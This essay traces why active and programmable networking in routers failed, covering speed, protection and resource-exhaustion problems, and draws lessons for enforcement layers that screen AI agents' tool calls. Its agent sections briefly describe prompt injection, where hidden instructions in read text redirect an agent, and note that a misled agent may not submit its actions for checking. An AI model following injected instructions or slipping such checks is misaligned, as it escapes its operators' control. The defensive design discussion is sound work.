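# Why active and programmable networking largely failed, and what enforcement layers for AI agents can learn

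## What active networking was, and why it bears on AI agents

Active networking was a research programme of the 1990s and early 2000s in which engineers tried to let people run their own programs on the routers that forward a network's traffic, as well as on the computers at its edges. The United States Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for much of the work. University and industrial laboratories built working prototypes, but hardly anyone deployed them outside research. The history is relevant again because software makers are putting programmable checkpoints between AI agents and their tools, and some of the designers borrow openly from networking.

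### How a packet crosses the Internet

The Internet carries data in packets, small blocks that each begin with a header containing the destination address and a few other fields. A packet travelling from a laptop to a web server passes through a chain of routers. Each router reads the destination address, looks it up in an internal table and sends the packet to the neighbour listed there. In a fast router of the late 1990s, one circuit card received the packet and did the lookup, a switching fabric carried the packet across the machine, and a second card queued it for the outgoing link. Engineers call this forwarding work the data plane. The control plane is the part of the network that decides how packets should travel, and so what the tables should contain.

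*Directions in Active Networks*, a 1998 overview of the field by Calvert, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, points out that users control the network only through the values they can put into the address field and a few other fields in a packet. The router runs the program that interprets those values, and in the 1990s only the manufacturer could, in practice, change that program.

Changing how routers handled traffic took years, more because of the agreement it required than because of the programming. Routers from different makers can exchange traffic because they all treat an Internet Protocol (IP) packet in roughly the same way, so anyone who wanted a new treatment had to get it accepted everywhere. Feamster, Rexford and Zegura describe the usual path in *The Road to SDN*. A researcher tried a new protocol in a small laboratory network, simulated it on a larger one and then, if money and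 motivation lasted, took it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises Internet protocols. Manufacturers then had to build the standard into their products, and network operators had to buy and install them. Manufacturers sold hardware and software as one closed package, so a third party could not simply add the protocol. They also hesitated to support a service before users wanted it, while users had little use for a service that few routers supported.

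*Towards an Active Network Architecture* (Tennenhouse and Wetherall, 1996) put the delay from prototype to large-scale deployment at about eight years. *A Survey of Active Network Research* (Tennenhouse, Smith and colleagues, 1997) put it at about ten. Both estimates came from people who wanted to shorten the delay, and neither paper gives the data behind its figure. Both do list proposals then awaiting deployment, including multicast (sending one stream to many receivers), support for mobile computers, and IPv6, the new version of IP. Networking researchers call this condition ossification, meaning that so much installed equipment expects a protocol in its present form that hardly anyone can change it.

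### The 1996 proposal

An active network is a network whose routers can run programs, supplied by users or operators, on the traffic passing through. David Tennenhouse and David Wetherall, both at MIT, wanted the industry to standardise a way of writing these programs and the resources they may use on a router, instead of standardising what every router does to every packet. A new service would then no longer need its own standard, because someone could write it as a program and load it onto the routers.

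The proposal offered two benefits. The first was new applications that need computation inside the network. For example, several people might watch a composite picture assembled from many remote sensors. If routers merge the sensor data on the way, less of it has to cross the slow links near the viewers, and anyone using the picture to steer a machine gets a quicker response. Calvert and colleagues later gave figures for a related case, sending one video stream to many receivers. They compared routers that thinned the stream intelligently when a link was congested with the standard method, in which the sender offers several streams and each receiver picks those its connection can carry. In a test network with two receivers, the one behind the congested link could decode two to three times as many frames with the routers' help. The other gained a good deal when routers had little buffer memory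 and almost nothing when they had plenty. With only two receivers, the test shows that the benefit existed but gives little evidence of how common it would be.

The other promise was faster innovation for everything else. With software separated from hardware, third parties could sell network services without making routers, and new hardware makers could enter the market without writing all the software. Users would decide which services spread, and no committee of vendors would have to approve them first.

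As evidence of demand, Tennenhouse and Wetherall pointed to equipment that customers were already buying, whose developers they called lead users. Firewalls blocked unwanted packets at the boundary of an organisation. Web proxies kept copies of pages close to readers. Gateways for mobile users adapted traffic passing between fast wired networks and slow wireless ones. Engineers now call such a device a middlebox, meaning that it sits on the path between sender and receiver and does more than forward packets. Orthodox network designers disapproved of middleboxes. Their best-known guide was the end-to-end argument, the principle that a function belongs at the endpoints if only they can carry it out completely and correctly. Middleboxes were flourishing anyway, each with its own ad hoc design, and Tennenhouse and Wetherall proposed replacing them all with one programmable platform. For instance,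 an administrator had to update a firewall by hand before a new application could get through it. On an active network, an application from an approved vendor could identify itself to the firewall and install the module it needed.

That argument showed that people would pay for computation inside the network, but not that they would pay for a common platform, since they were getting by without one.

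The paper acknowledges that its approach "opens a Pandora's box of safety, security, and resource allocation issues". Strangers would share a router, and a faulty or hostile program could run without end, fill the memory or flood the links with copies of itself. In the defences the paper sketches, each program would run in a temporary environment that the router destroys afterwards, with a default allowance of processor time and storage, and would have to prove its authority before it got more. The paper leaves open how to manage those authorisations across the Internet's many separate administrations, a question it suggests may be among the most important still unsolved. Administrators would be swamped if they had to coordinate the details by hand.

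### Who supplies the code

The field had two models of how a program reaches a router. In the capsule model, every packet carries or names the program that routers run to forward it, and the sender chooses that program. This model was usually compared to a PostScript printer, which receives each page as a small program and runs it to print the page. When a capsule reaches a router, its program runs, may store information there for later capsules, and sends zero or more capsules onward. Because a long program would often be larger than the data it travels with, a capsule can carry just the program's name and let the router fetch the code. ANTS, the MIT group's own capsule system, worked this way.

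In the programmable switch model, packets keep their ordinary form. Code reaches the router separately, before the traffic does, and each packet's header determines which loaded program processes it. Tennenhouse and Wetherall imagined a "back door" through which a router's operator could load new code after proving their identity and having the router inspect the code.

How the code travels and who chooses it are separate matters, though in practice they went together. Tennenhouse and colleagues allowed for users who load their own routines into a programmable switch, and the 1996 paper concedes that a network built on either model could imitate the other. But an operator can guard a separate loading channel, and the 1997 survey recommends one for networks where administrators pick the programs. With capsules, whoever sends the packet chooses the code. An operator who loads code into their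 own router is responsible for the result and can remove the code, whereas an operator whose router runs capsules has agreed in advance to run programs from people they have never dealt with. Most of the objections to active networking therefore apply more strongly to the capsule model.

Serious proponents of active networking did not expect ordinary people to write router programs. Calvert and colleagues noted that anyone can in principle program their own PC, but few do. They expected specialist developers to write the services, users to pick options, and network providers to charge for the extras. Feamster and colleagues think the image of packets full of Java code written by end users damaged the field, because it let critics dismiss active networking as unsafe and remote from real networks. Some researchers also used the models together. The SwitchWare project at the University of Pennsylvania,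 which Smith and Nettles (2004) describe from the inside in *Active Networking*, used small programs in packets to link larger services already on the router.

After two decades, Wetherall and Tennenhouse (2019) observed in *Retrospective on “Towards an Active Network Architecture”* that people mostly remember the capsule, "the first, more extreme vision", and that the operator's version has proved far more practical.

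### The DARPA programme and its common node

In the early 1980s, a Swedish packet-radio system called Softnet already interpreted packets of program code, but it was DARPA funding that turned scattered experiments into a field. In 1994 and 1995, DARPA's researchers discussed the shortcomings of existing networks, chiefly the difficulty of fitting new technology and new services into shared infrastructure. Smith and Nettles recount that a DARPA study group then drew up a research agenda, which Gary Minden, a manager at the agency, turned into a call for proposals. They also report that a group of laboratories held teleconferences in the autumn of 1995 to divide the work among themselves before they applied. By 1997, groups at MIT, Pennsylvania, Columbia, Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech and several other places were working on active networks. DARPA's *Active Networks* (1998), a later call for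 proposals, still described the aim as "a radically new network architecture, based on programmable infrastructure".

Each laboratory had its own language and its own idea of what a packet program should be able to do. DARPA's researchers therefore agreed on a common design for the router, or node, that would let the rival systems run side by side. Calvert (1999), in *Architectural Framework for Active Networks*, set it down in a draft dated July of that year. It has three layers:

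- The node operating system shares out the router's link capacity, processor time and storage, and keeps the programs above it from interfering with one another.
- Execution environments run on top of it. Each is a virtual machine with its own programming interface. One might accept any program at all, while another might do nothing except ordinary IP forwarding, so that conventional traffic could pass through the same node.
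- Active applications are the programs that run in an execution environment and provide a service from one end of the network to the other.

When a packet arrives at such a node, a classifier compares its headers with patterns that the execution environments have registered. A type number in a special header can direct the packet to a particular environment. That environment runs the relevant program, and the node queues any resulting packets for the outgoing links. The node drops packets that match no pattern.

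The design also included a small security system. Whenever a program made a request to the node operating system, such as for more bandwidth, it had to name the party it was acting for. An enforcement engine checked that party's credentials and looked in a policy database to see whether the node's administration allowed the request. Execution environments could add rules but could not override the node's. The draft assumes that many administrations run the nodes and that trust among them varies. It leaves network-wide security to whoever designs a particular network on this architecture. The part on how active packets would cross the ordinary Internet contains only a note that the text is still to come.

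Researchers built systems to this design. The Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California wrote an execution environment for control-plane programs and, according to ISI's *ARP Project*, installed it permanently on a group of nodes of the ABone, the programme's experimental network. DARPA also looked for military uses. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications, a $6.5 million Navy contract with the security company Network Associates aimed to combine active networks with intrusion detection, so that the network could stop an attack before it reached its target.

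Active networking failed in the sense that almost nobody deployed the original design. Feamster and colleagues record that the technologies "did not see widespread deployment", and Wetherall and Tennenhouse admit that industry did not directly adopt any of the results. The prototypes did run, however, and part of the ambition survived in software-defined networking (SDN), in which one logically centralized control program sets the forwarding rules of many simple switches.

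### The question for AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions in several steps. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to outside software to, for example, read a file, send an email or make a payment. Agents read a lot of text that their owners did not write, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. Shaw (2026) argues in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* that an operator therefore cannot rely on the model's own choice of action. The remedy is an enforcement layer, software outside the model that intercepts an agent's actions and allows, changes, blocks or escalates them under a policy. The policy is a set of written rules that comes from someone other than the agent. In Shaw's running example, a research assistant may search company filings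 but may not request more than 100 results at a time. A deterministic check, which always gives the same answer to the same request, can enforce that limit. It is harder to write fixed rules for whether an email discloses more than the recipient ought to know, so some designers use a model-based check, in which another AI model judges whether the action is appropriate.

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue that the network is the natural place for these controls, and propose pairing each agent with a separate program that screens every message and outside request. Their co-author Nick Feamster also co-wrote the history of SDN. The question of who supplies the code has returned as well. Shaw's operator writes one policy for many calls, whereas in *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, a language model writes a new policy for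 each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent starts work.

The comparison is loose in one important respect, the source of the danger. Operators of an active network had to worry about the program itself, because a stranger might have supplied it. An enforcement layer's program is supposed to be trustworthy, and the danger lies in the requests that pass through it, so the layer is closer to a firewall than to a router running capsules.

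Engineers have blamed the failure of active networking on slow routers, the danger of running strangers' code, a mistaken view of where functions belong, the lack of an urgent use, and giving control to the wrong people. Speed seems the least likely of these problems to apply to enforcement layers for AI agents, since an agent makes far fewer tool calls than a router forwards packets. The need for agreement may be harder to avoid, because a layer that covers agents and tools from many companies needs those companies to settle on a common interface. In the 1990s, reaching that kind of agreement took up a large part of the eight or ten years.

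## How active networks ran code in routers, and the case that they were too slow

Critics of active networking worried mainly about security and speed, and speed was easier to measure. The best evidence comes from ANTS, MIT's capsule system. In *Active network vision and reality*, Wetherall (1999) describes two years of building and using ANTS, measures the overhead of each step, and admits where the 1996 proposal had to change. By then ANTS was about 10,000 lines of Java, had been public since late 1997, and was widely used by research groups.

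### One capsule's route through ANTS

On the ordinary Internet, a sender has to use rules of thumb and error messages to infer the largest packet that every link on a path will carry. With ANTS, a capsule can travel the path and record the smallest limit along the way. Wetherall built this service and at least four others.

A developer writes the forwarding routine, the short program that routers will run on the capsule, in a restricted form of Java and lists it in a directory under a readable name. The sender's software fetches the code from the directory and registers it with the nearest active node, a router that can run capsule programs. That node computes a fingerprint of the code with MD5, which reduces a file of any length to a 128-bit number. Anyone with the code can compute this number, and it should be impossible to write different code that matches it. The sender's software puts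 the fingerprint into the type field of each capsule.

The capsule also has the source address, destination address and hop limit of a normal IP packet. ANTS adds the address of the last active node the capsule visited, and the routine can define fields of its own. In this example, one such field holds the smallest limit so far. When the capsule reaches the next active node, the following happens:

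1. The node looks up the type field in its cache of code.
2. If the code is missing, the node sends a request to the previous active node, whose address is in the capsule. That node very probably has the code, because it ran the same routine moments earlier.
3. The previous node sends the code, and the new node stores it. The new node can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that this is the code the capsule named.
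4. The node runs the routine, which updates the capsule's fields and sends the capsule onward.

If one of these messages is lost, the node discards the capsule, and the application must recover as it would from any lost packet. An ordinary router on the path ignores the type field and forwards the capsule by its destination address.

Wetherall limited the code for each service to 16 KB so that transferring it would put little load on the network. He did not find the limit hard to meet. The individual routines in his two most realistic services, a multicast protocol and a scheme for steering web requests to nearby copies of a page, took up between 1.7 and 4.3 KB.

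The routine runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps it away from the node's own software and from other services' data, and a timer stops it if it runs too long. The routine can reach outside the sandbox only through ten calls. Three read the node's address, its clock and the link on which the capsule arrived. Another three store, fetch and delete objects in a temporary memory that the node clears after a short time. The remaining four send the capsule towards another node, deliver it to an application, write a debugging message, and check whether the node offers any extra functions. All ten finish quickly because none waits for a disk or for a reply from elsewhere on the network.

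A capsule could not set up a web cache or a video converter inside a router, because the calls available to it included neither timers nor permanent storage. Wetherall found that capsule code mostly acted as "glue" between functions the node already had, whereas the 1996 proposal had expected applications to move their own computation into the network. A typical routine therefore did little work, which made the speed problem easier. The routines in his two realistic services took between 1.05 and 1.82 times as long as plain capsule forwarding.

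### Why capsules came to name their code

An early experiment at MIT put small programs into the option field of ordinary IP packets. Wetherall dropped this approach in ANTS because the code took up space in each packet and every router had to convert it into a form that would run efficiently. Most of this conversion was repeated work, because the applications he tried sent the same code down the same path again and again. He expected the same in a large network, where people might try many new services over the years but a few would account for nearly all the traffic at any one time.

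Loading code is slow compared with forwarding. The prototype spent about a millisecond on each message of a code transfer, and a service could need 16 messages. Wetherall estimated that a node had to forward around 1,000 capsules for loading to have a negligible effect on performance, about 1%. A long video stream sends that many packets, but a short query sends too few, so it incurs the full loading delay unless someone else has recently used the same service on the same path. Wetherall calculated that this delay would stay within the normal variation in Internet transit times, 0.1 to 1 second. He put off any serious study of caching until people had more experience with large active networks, but hardly anyone built one, so the efficiency of ANTS rests on a plausible guess about traffic.

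The fingerprint also removed the need for a central registry, which normally assigns each protocol a number, because ANTS derived the number from the code itself. A node could check that it had the right code without trusting the sender. Two versions of a program counted as separate services, so they could not be confused. Wetherall first heard the idea from DARPA's Gary Minden.

But ANTS still needed the directory, because people ask for a service by name, such as "the multicast service", and a fingerprint identifies only one exact piece of code. Anyone who tampered with the directory could give users the fingerprint of the wrong code, and the code they fetched would match it. All active nodes also still had to agree on the address format, how to compute fingerprints, the procedure for fetching code and the ten calls. Changing any of these would have been as slow as changing an Internet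 protocol, though there were far fewer things to agree on.

### How other systems ran packet programs

Smart Packets, a project at the company BBN, kept the whole program in the packet. This was practical because the project served only network management, such as collecting diagnostic information from routers. Niculescu (1999) explains in *Survey of Active Network Research* that each program had to fit into a single Ethernet frame, which left it about 1 KB, and that BBN designed a compact language to make this possible. A program stored nothing on the router for later packets, and the router checked its credentials before running it. Management packets are few compared with users' traffic, so speed mattered less in Smart Packets than in ANTS.

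The University of Pennsylvania's PLAN, the Packet Language for Active Networks, also put programs in packets but was meant for all traffic. Its designers made this practical by limiting what the programs could do. A PLAN program always terminates, and it cannot by itself change anything stored on the router. To do more, it must call a service on the router, which can require proof of identity. Routers can therefore run the great majority of packets without a slow cryptographic check.

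PLAN was the top layer of SwitchWare. *The SwitchWare Active Network Architecture* (Alexander, Arbaugh and colleagues, 1998) describes two layers beneath it. The middle layer holds extensions, which are larger programs that a router can load while running. The bottom layer is a fixed base that checks the integrity of the software above it. Packet programs have to be light because the router runs one for every packet, but extensions run only when a packet calls them, so they can be slower and more elaborate.

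Their example is a multicast stream from which several receivers miss the same packet. If each receiver reports the loss to the source, the reports can overwhelm it. An active report packet would instead leave a marker at each router on its way to the source. A second report of the same loss that reached a marked router would add its sender to the retransmission list there and would not need to continue to the source.

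*Active Bridging*, by Alexander, Shaw and colleagues, describes the project's first prototype, a bridge between local networks that an operator could reprogram while it carried traffic. The operator could switch the bridge from one loop-avoidance protocol to another, and it went back to the old one if the new one failed a check.

In *PAN*, Nygren, Garland and Kaashoek (1999) tested how fast capsules could run. PAN, another MIT system, kept the fingerprints and code cache of ANTS but ran capsule code as native Intel instructions. It also processed capsules in the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, so packets no longer had to be copied to a separate program and back. This version had no protection against faulty or hostile capsules.

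### What the measurements showed

Wetherall tested ANTS on a Sun Ultra 1 workstation with an early release of Java 1.2. He ran the simplest useful service, which did the same thing as ordinary IP forwarding. For comparison, he ran two relays on the same machine, one in Java and one in C, that forwarded packets without examining them.

ANTS forwarded about 1,700 small capsules a second, reached 16 Mbps with large packets, and delayed each capsule by 500 to 700 microseconds. The Java relay had similar throughput, even though it did no capsule processing. The C relay had three to four times as much. Wetherall called his results unimpressive by production standards but thought them good enough for access links of up to 1.5 Mbps, a common speed for a leased business line.

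He then timed the separate steps for a 512-byte capsule. Grouped by purpose, they come to:

| Work on each capsule | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| Receiving and sending through the operating system | 260 |
| Converting between a packet and a Java object | 200 |
| Steps that ordinary IP forwarding also needs | 100 |
| Steps that only ANTS needs (finding the program and starting it) | 30 |
| Other | 25 |
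| Total | 615 |

On these figures, capsules add 30 microseconds to the 100 that ordinary forwarding needs, an overhead of about 30%. This calculation leaves out the first two rows, which make up three-quarters of the measured time. Wetherall excluded them, arguing that a version written without Java and running in the kernel would avoid them. He also took the 100 microseconds from IP-like steps inside his own Java program, not from a real router. He accepted that the result was only approximate. The projection is reasonable, but the profile alone could not confirm it.

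PAN's results largely confirmed it. Nygren and colleagues connected three 200 MHz PCs in a row with 100 Mbps Ethernet and sent 10,000 test capsules at each packet size. The middle machine forwarded them either as an ordinary Linux router or as a PAN node. Ordinary forwarding took about 50 microseconds for a 128-byte packet and 160 for a 1,500-byte one. PAN added roughly 20 microseconds at either size, or 38% for the small packets and 13% for the large ones. By comparison, copying a 1,500-byte packet once took about 25 microseconds. PAN could use the link's full capacity with packets above about 800 bytes.

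The same experiments separate the overhead of Java from the overhead of running outside the kernel. For 128-byte packets, PAN's overhead was about 19 microseconds with native code in the kernel, 83 with native code outside it, and 398 with Java outside it. Leaving the kernel multiplied the overhead by more than four, and switching to Java multiplied it by almost five again. Wetherall had blamed Java and running outside the kernel for the slowness of ANTS, and PAN's figures support him. Much of the Java overhead came from creating objects and from garbage collection, which reclaims unused memory and stopped all capsule processing for hundreds of microseconds each time it ran.

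PAN was fast partly because it left out protection, so its speed did not show that a safe system would be fast too. Two systems from the Pennsylvania researchers give some evidence on this. *PLANet* (Hicks, Moore and colleagues, 1999) describes an experimental network in which every packet contained a PLAN program. On 300 MHz PCs, the network routed 48 Mbps and could switch over 5,000 packets a second, even though it ran outside the kernel and interpreted its programs. PLAN's successor, SNAP, ran in the Linux kernel, and Smith and Nettles report that it was only a few percent slower than Linux's own IP forwarding. SNAP achieved this by restricting programs even further than PLAN did. Its programs can only jump forwards, so they cannot contain loops.

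The headline figures for both ANTS and PAN come from capsules whose programs only forward them. They measure the overhead of making a router programmable, and any program that does more adds its own running time.

### How many cycles a packet gets

The time a processor can spend on a packet depends on how soon the next one arrives:

cycles per packet = processor cycles per second × bits per packet ÷ link speed in bits per second

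Wetherall calculated how many cycles a 1 GHz processor could spend on each packet from a 1 Gbps link. If packets average 128 bytes, the link delivers almost a million a second, which leaves about 1,000 cycles for each. If the link runs at 100 Mbps and only one packet in ten needs a program, the budget rises to 100,000 cycles for each packet that needs one. An enforcement layer that checked 100 tool calls a second on the same processor would have ten million cycles for each call.

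PAN's 20 microseconds on a 200 MHz processor are up to 4,000 cycles, four times the budget for the gigabit link. But ordinary Linux forwarding on the same machine took 50 microseconds for a small packet, or up to 10,000 cycles. PCs of this kind could not have kept up with a gigabit link carrying small packets even without capsules.

The fast routers of the time forwarded packets in hardware. Wetherall put a PC-based router at 70,000 packets a second or more, enough to fill a 100 Mbps link with packets of typical size. A high-end commercial router could forward about 4 million 70-byte packets a second, enough to fill a 2.4 Gbps link. At that rate, a 1 GHz processor would have only 250 cycles for each packet. To run a capsule program on every packet, the router's operator would have had to move the traffic from hardware into software. That would have made forwarding about 50 times slower, even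 without counting the time the programs took to run.

### Whether speed was decisive

In 1998, Dan Decasper and Bernhard Plattner argued that virtual machines, interpreters and run-time checks would keep active networking from reaching gigabit speeds in the near future. Niculescu reports their calculation that a 300 MHz computer on a 10 Gbps link has 234 cycles to receive, process and forward a 1 KB packet. In their alternative, DAN, a packet lists the functions it needs, and the router fetches them from trusted servers as compiled code.

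Other figures in Niculescu's survey also suggest that active networks were slow. Java code of the time had a 1,500% slowdown relative to native C, and Caml, the language of SwitchWare's extensions, had a 1,000% slowdown. The active bridge carried 16 Mbps, while the same machines reached 76 Mbps without a bridge between them. It was also unclear whether faster processors would solve the problem. Niculescu believed that processors were improving faster than networks, but engineers who designed gigabit routers assumed the opposite.

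Niculescu also defends active networks on the grounds that computation would add little to the delay that distance already causes. A packet needs about 50 milliseconds to cross 10,000 km, and most users would accept 55 in return for a better service. With 1 GHz processors, the extra 5 milliseconds would allow five million cycles of computation along the route. This is a good answer to the complaint that programs delay packets, but it does not address how many packets a router can process. If ten routers shared the five million cycles equally, each would use 500,000 on every packet. A single processor could then handle only 2,000 packets a second, while a gigabit link can deliver hundreds of times as many.

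Wetherall replied that the fastest routers did not need to run capsules. ANTS let a network have only some active routers, so routers in the core could keep forwarding in hardware at full speed. He expected active nodes to appear first on end-users' machines and on routers next to slow access links, and to spread to faster routers later. A node could also run programs for some services and treat the rest as ordinary traffic. An operator could attach a PC to a fast router and divert only the capsules to the PC. Within a router, each port could have its own processor, because capsule programs on different ports did not have to coordinate. That helps a router with many links, but the processor for a single fast link still has very few cycles per packet.

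Smith and Nettles came to a similar view in 2004. Almost all access networks then ran below 100 Mbps, and several active systems ran at or near that speed. For heavier work, their group had built a programmable hardware pipeline that did tasks such as error correction at 155 Mbps. It was the least flexible system in their comparison because it could run only what fitted into its logic chips.

Confining capsules to the edge had drawbacks. Some services, such as the standard multicast protocols, assume that every router in a region takes part, and Wetherall had to redesign them to work around routers that did not. He found this difficult but usually possible. The proposal also became less distinctive, because firewalls and web proxies were already doing similar work at the edge.

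The speed objection was therefore sound for the core of the network in 1999, and it ruled out the most ambitious version of active networking, in which every router runs a program for every packet. But it does not explain the whole failure well. If speed had been the main obstacle, active nodes should have spread on the slower links at the edge, where even the Java prototype was fast enough for some uses, and they did not. A service confined to the edge may have been worth too little to bother with, but that would be a lack of demand, which faster processors would not have fixed.

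The objection still holds in a narrower form, because the fast systems either gave up protection or restricted what programs could do. PAN ran native code at close to ordinary forwarding speed, but without protection. SNAP provided protection but didn't allow loops, while ANTS allowed richer programs and was slow. Wetherall thought that better techniques could close this gap. Adding checks to native code, for example, was known to slow it by only 4 to 20%, but he had not built this into ANTS. Much later, switch chips ran operators' programs at hardware speed, though only programs of a limited form.

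The people who built the capsule systems came to see speed as a smaller problem than security. Wetherall wrote that he found security harder than performance, since a slow implementation only limits where capsules can be used. In *Experiences with Capsule-based Active Networking*, Hicks, Moore and colleagues (2002) judged from work with ANTS and PLANet that such systems could be fast enough to be useful, though they had an obvious interest in that verdict. They were less confident about denial of service, in which a program uses up a network's resources so that others cannot use the network, and they listed such problems as still open.

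## The case that shared programmable routers could not be made safe

In debates about active networking, "security" covered two problems. A stranger's program might damage the router or interfere with other people's programs, which Wetherall calls a protection threat. Or it might use so much processor time, memory or link capacity that everyone else's traffic suffers, even if it breaks nothing, which he calls a resource management threat. By 1999 he had good answers to protection threats but only partial answers to resource management threats.

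### Keeping programs apart

Wetherall could think of only three ways for one service's code to make a router mishandle another service's capsules. The code could corrupt the router's software. Someone could pass off forged or damaged code as the other service's. Or one service could tamper with data that another had stored on the router.

ANTS relied on its sandbox to guard against corruption. Java does not let a program turn a number into a memory address, so a capsule routine cannot reach memory that the node has not given it. ANTS relied on the fingerprint in each capsule to guard against forgery. To guard against tampering, it divided the temporary store by fingerprint so that a routine could find only its own service's objects. Routines could read the node's ordinary routes but not change them.

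Strict separation was too restrictive, because a service often needs several kinds of capsule that share data. One kind might record a route at each node and another might follow it. ANTS allowed this by computing fingerprints in two steps. If H is the fingerprint function and A and B are two routines that belong together, their group fingerprint is g = H(A, B). Capsules that run A carry the type H(A, g), and those that run B carry H(B, g). A node that holds both routines can recompute these fingerprints and give the two types a common store. If an outsider added a routine C, the group fingerprint would change, and the node would treat the result as a new service with an empty store.

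ANTS also did not let a capsule change its type or create capsules of another service. The sender therefore decided how a capsule would be handled when it sent the capsule, and no other program could change that along the way.

Wetherall concluded that ANTS kept services apart as well as the Internet kept its protocols apart, even though strangers wrote the code for its services. Each node enforced the rules by itself, without checking anyone's identity. Neither ANTS nor the Internet protected users of the same service from one another.

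These defences could be no more secure than the Java system they ran on. Smith and Nettles rated ANTS as less secure than their own PLAN and SNAP, partly because of security problems in the Java virtual machine. In *A Secure PLAN*, Hicks, Keromytis and Smith (2003) raise a different concern, that killing a program for exceeding its limits can leave shared data half changed. Such engineering problems were hard, but researchers were solving them. PLAN avoided this one because its programs always finish by themselves, and a group at the University of Utah solved it for Java with a virtual machine that delays the kill until the program has finished with any shared objects.

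### Why ANTS could not have a firewall

ANTS protected capsules from one another by preventing one type from controlling the forwarding of another. This made firewalls difficult to build, because a firewall has to decide whether other people's packets may pass. Wetherall gives the firewall as his typical example of a difficult service, and adds that ANTS was not meant for such services and that a router programmable by its administrator would suit them better. Yet Tennenhouse and Wetherall had hoped to bring firewalls and other devices onto their common platform.

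It would be hard to remove this limitation without giving up the open access that made ANTS distinctive.

A check is of little use if senders can opt out of it, so whoever writes the check needs power over packets from senders who never chose it. If every user had that power, any user could block anyone else's packets. Network operators must therefore limit it to certain people and be able to identify them.

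When the Utah group built on ANTS, their users wanted to give certain programs special privileges (Stack, Eide and Lepreau, *Bees*, 2003). ANTS could not authenticate the code that made a request, so it could not safely let a program do even something as simple as opening a file. The group wrote a replacement, Bees, in which a separate agent on each node checks signatures and grants privileges. An enforcement layer for AI agents needs the same kind of authority as a firewall, because an agent misled by a prompt injection cannot be relied on to submit its actions for checking.

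Hicks and colleagues built a firewall for PLANet, an active network. An ordinary firewall reads a packet's header to see what kind of traffic it is, but an active packet's header does not show what its program will do, and analysing every program would be slow. Their firewall therefore let foreign packets in but restricted what they could do. It wrapped each packet's program in a few lines of code that stopped it from sending further packets. The code also ran the program under a "guest" identity, from which the receiving machine had removed any risky services.

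They tested this on three 300 MHz PCs in a row, with the firewall in the middle. A machine inside the trusted network sent a ping, a simple request for a reply, to one outside. The firewall raised the round-trip time by about a third, from 2.13 to 2.91 milliseconds for empty packets and from 3.06 to 4.03 for full ones. Between a third and a half of the increase came from signing and verifying packets. They calculated that a version without those steps would add only 20% for empty packets and 11% for full ones, and it would be safe to leave them out, since nobody gains by posing as a guest with fewer rights.

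Active networks could have firewalls, but PLANet's worked because the network had privileged services that ordinary packets could not override. The firewall's power came from the network's administrator, as in a conventional network.

### The capsule that bounces between neighbours

Wetherall distinguished three threats to the network's resources. A capsule might use too much at a single node, a capsule and its descendants might use too much across many nodes, or an application might send too many capsules.

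A node can limit excessive use of its own resources. When the ANTS timer stopped a routine, the node also unloaded the service's code and data. It also reduced a capsule's hop limit, the counter that normally falls by one at each node, when the capsule stored objects or sent further capsules. These limits were crude, and the prototype left some resources, such as stack memory, unlimited. But Wetherall wanted to prevent gross errors, not to divide the node's resources fairly.

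Active networks inherited the Internet's problem with senders flooding the network. The Internet relied largely on senders to slow down when links were congested, and had no good way to restrain those who refused. Programmability made this worse. Hicks and colleagues point out that an attacker needs fewer packets to overwhelm a machine if each packet can trigger more work.

The threat unique to active networks was excessive use spread across many nodes. Wetherall gives the example of a capsule whose routine sends it back to the neighbour it just came from. The neighbour runs the same routine and returns it. The two nodes can pass the capsule back and forth until its 8-bit hop limit, which can start as high as 255, reaches zero. He estimates that one such capsule might cause as much forwarding work as 100 capsules normally would. Each crossing uses the same link, so someone sending these capsules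 at 1 Mbps could put more than 100 Mbps on it in each direction.

Neither node would see anything wrong by its own rules. The routine is short, stores nothing and sends one capsule for each one it receives, as ordinary forwarding does. The harm lies in the whole journey, and each node sees one step of it. (Limits on what an AI agent does over many steps raise a similar difficulty.)

Conventional packets seldom cause this problem, because a small group of developers designed the forwarding rules and the resources needed to carry a packet are roughly known. Even those developers made mistakes. Wetherall cites the "Smurf" attacks of 1998, in which a single packet sent to a network's broadcast address could trigger replies from many machines. In an active network, anyone could write a program with such a flaw.

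### Dividing the hop limit

A capsule that copies itself is more dangerous than one that only bounces between routers. ANTS required only that a new capsule have a lower hop limit than its parent. Stack and colleagues note that a malicious program could therefore start with a high limit and produce a very large number of children.

PLAN's designers closed this gap by making each packet share its allowance with the packets it creates. The University of Pennsylvania's *The resource bound*, part of PLAN's documentation, explains the rule with its own bouncing program, ping_pong. Every packet starts with a number of units and loses one at each hop. If it creates another packet, it must transfer some of its remaining units to the new one. A packet with 60 units might give 25 to one child and 30 to another, which leaves it with 5. The packet and all its descendants can make at most 60 hops in total.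 A packet without enough units for its next hop stops, and the sender receives a message unless the packet's program handles the error.

This prevents runaway copying, but Wetherall thought it insufficient. Multicast legitimately needs many hops, since one packet may have to reach thousands of receivers, so a network that supports it has to permit large allowances. A hop count also doesn't show where the hops happen. A thousand hops may be an efficient way to deliver a video across a continent, but could swamp two neighbours if they all happened between them. Wetherall wanted a rule against concentrated activity, which neither system had.

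PLAN's guarantee that every program ends also didn't prevent a short program from doing an enormous amount of work. Hicks and colleagues give the example of a program in which each function calls the previous one twice. With n functions, it makes 2ⁿ − 1 calls, so five short lines produce 31 calls and 40 would produce about a trillion. They proposed banning such patterns so that the work a packet can cause grows only in proportion to its size and its allowance, a standard that SNAP met. But Hicks and colleagues considered only attacks on individual nodes and left the "much harder" problem of network-wide denial of service to other methods.

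In Bees, by contrast, a service's author declares how its capsules will behave, for example that each ping may be returned once, and the node's agent decides whether to accept those limits. This gives the node more information than a hop count. However, the limits are renewed whenever a capsule arrives, so it seems a bouncing capsule could continue as long as both nodes accepted the service. Stack and colleagues themselves place Bees among the systems that secure individual nodes without guaranteeing the safety of the network.

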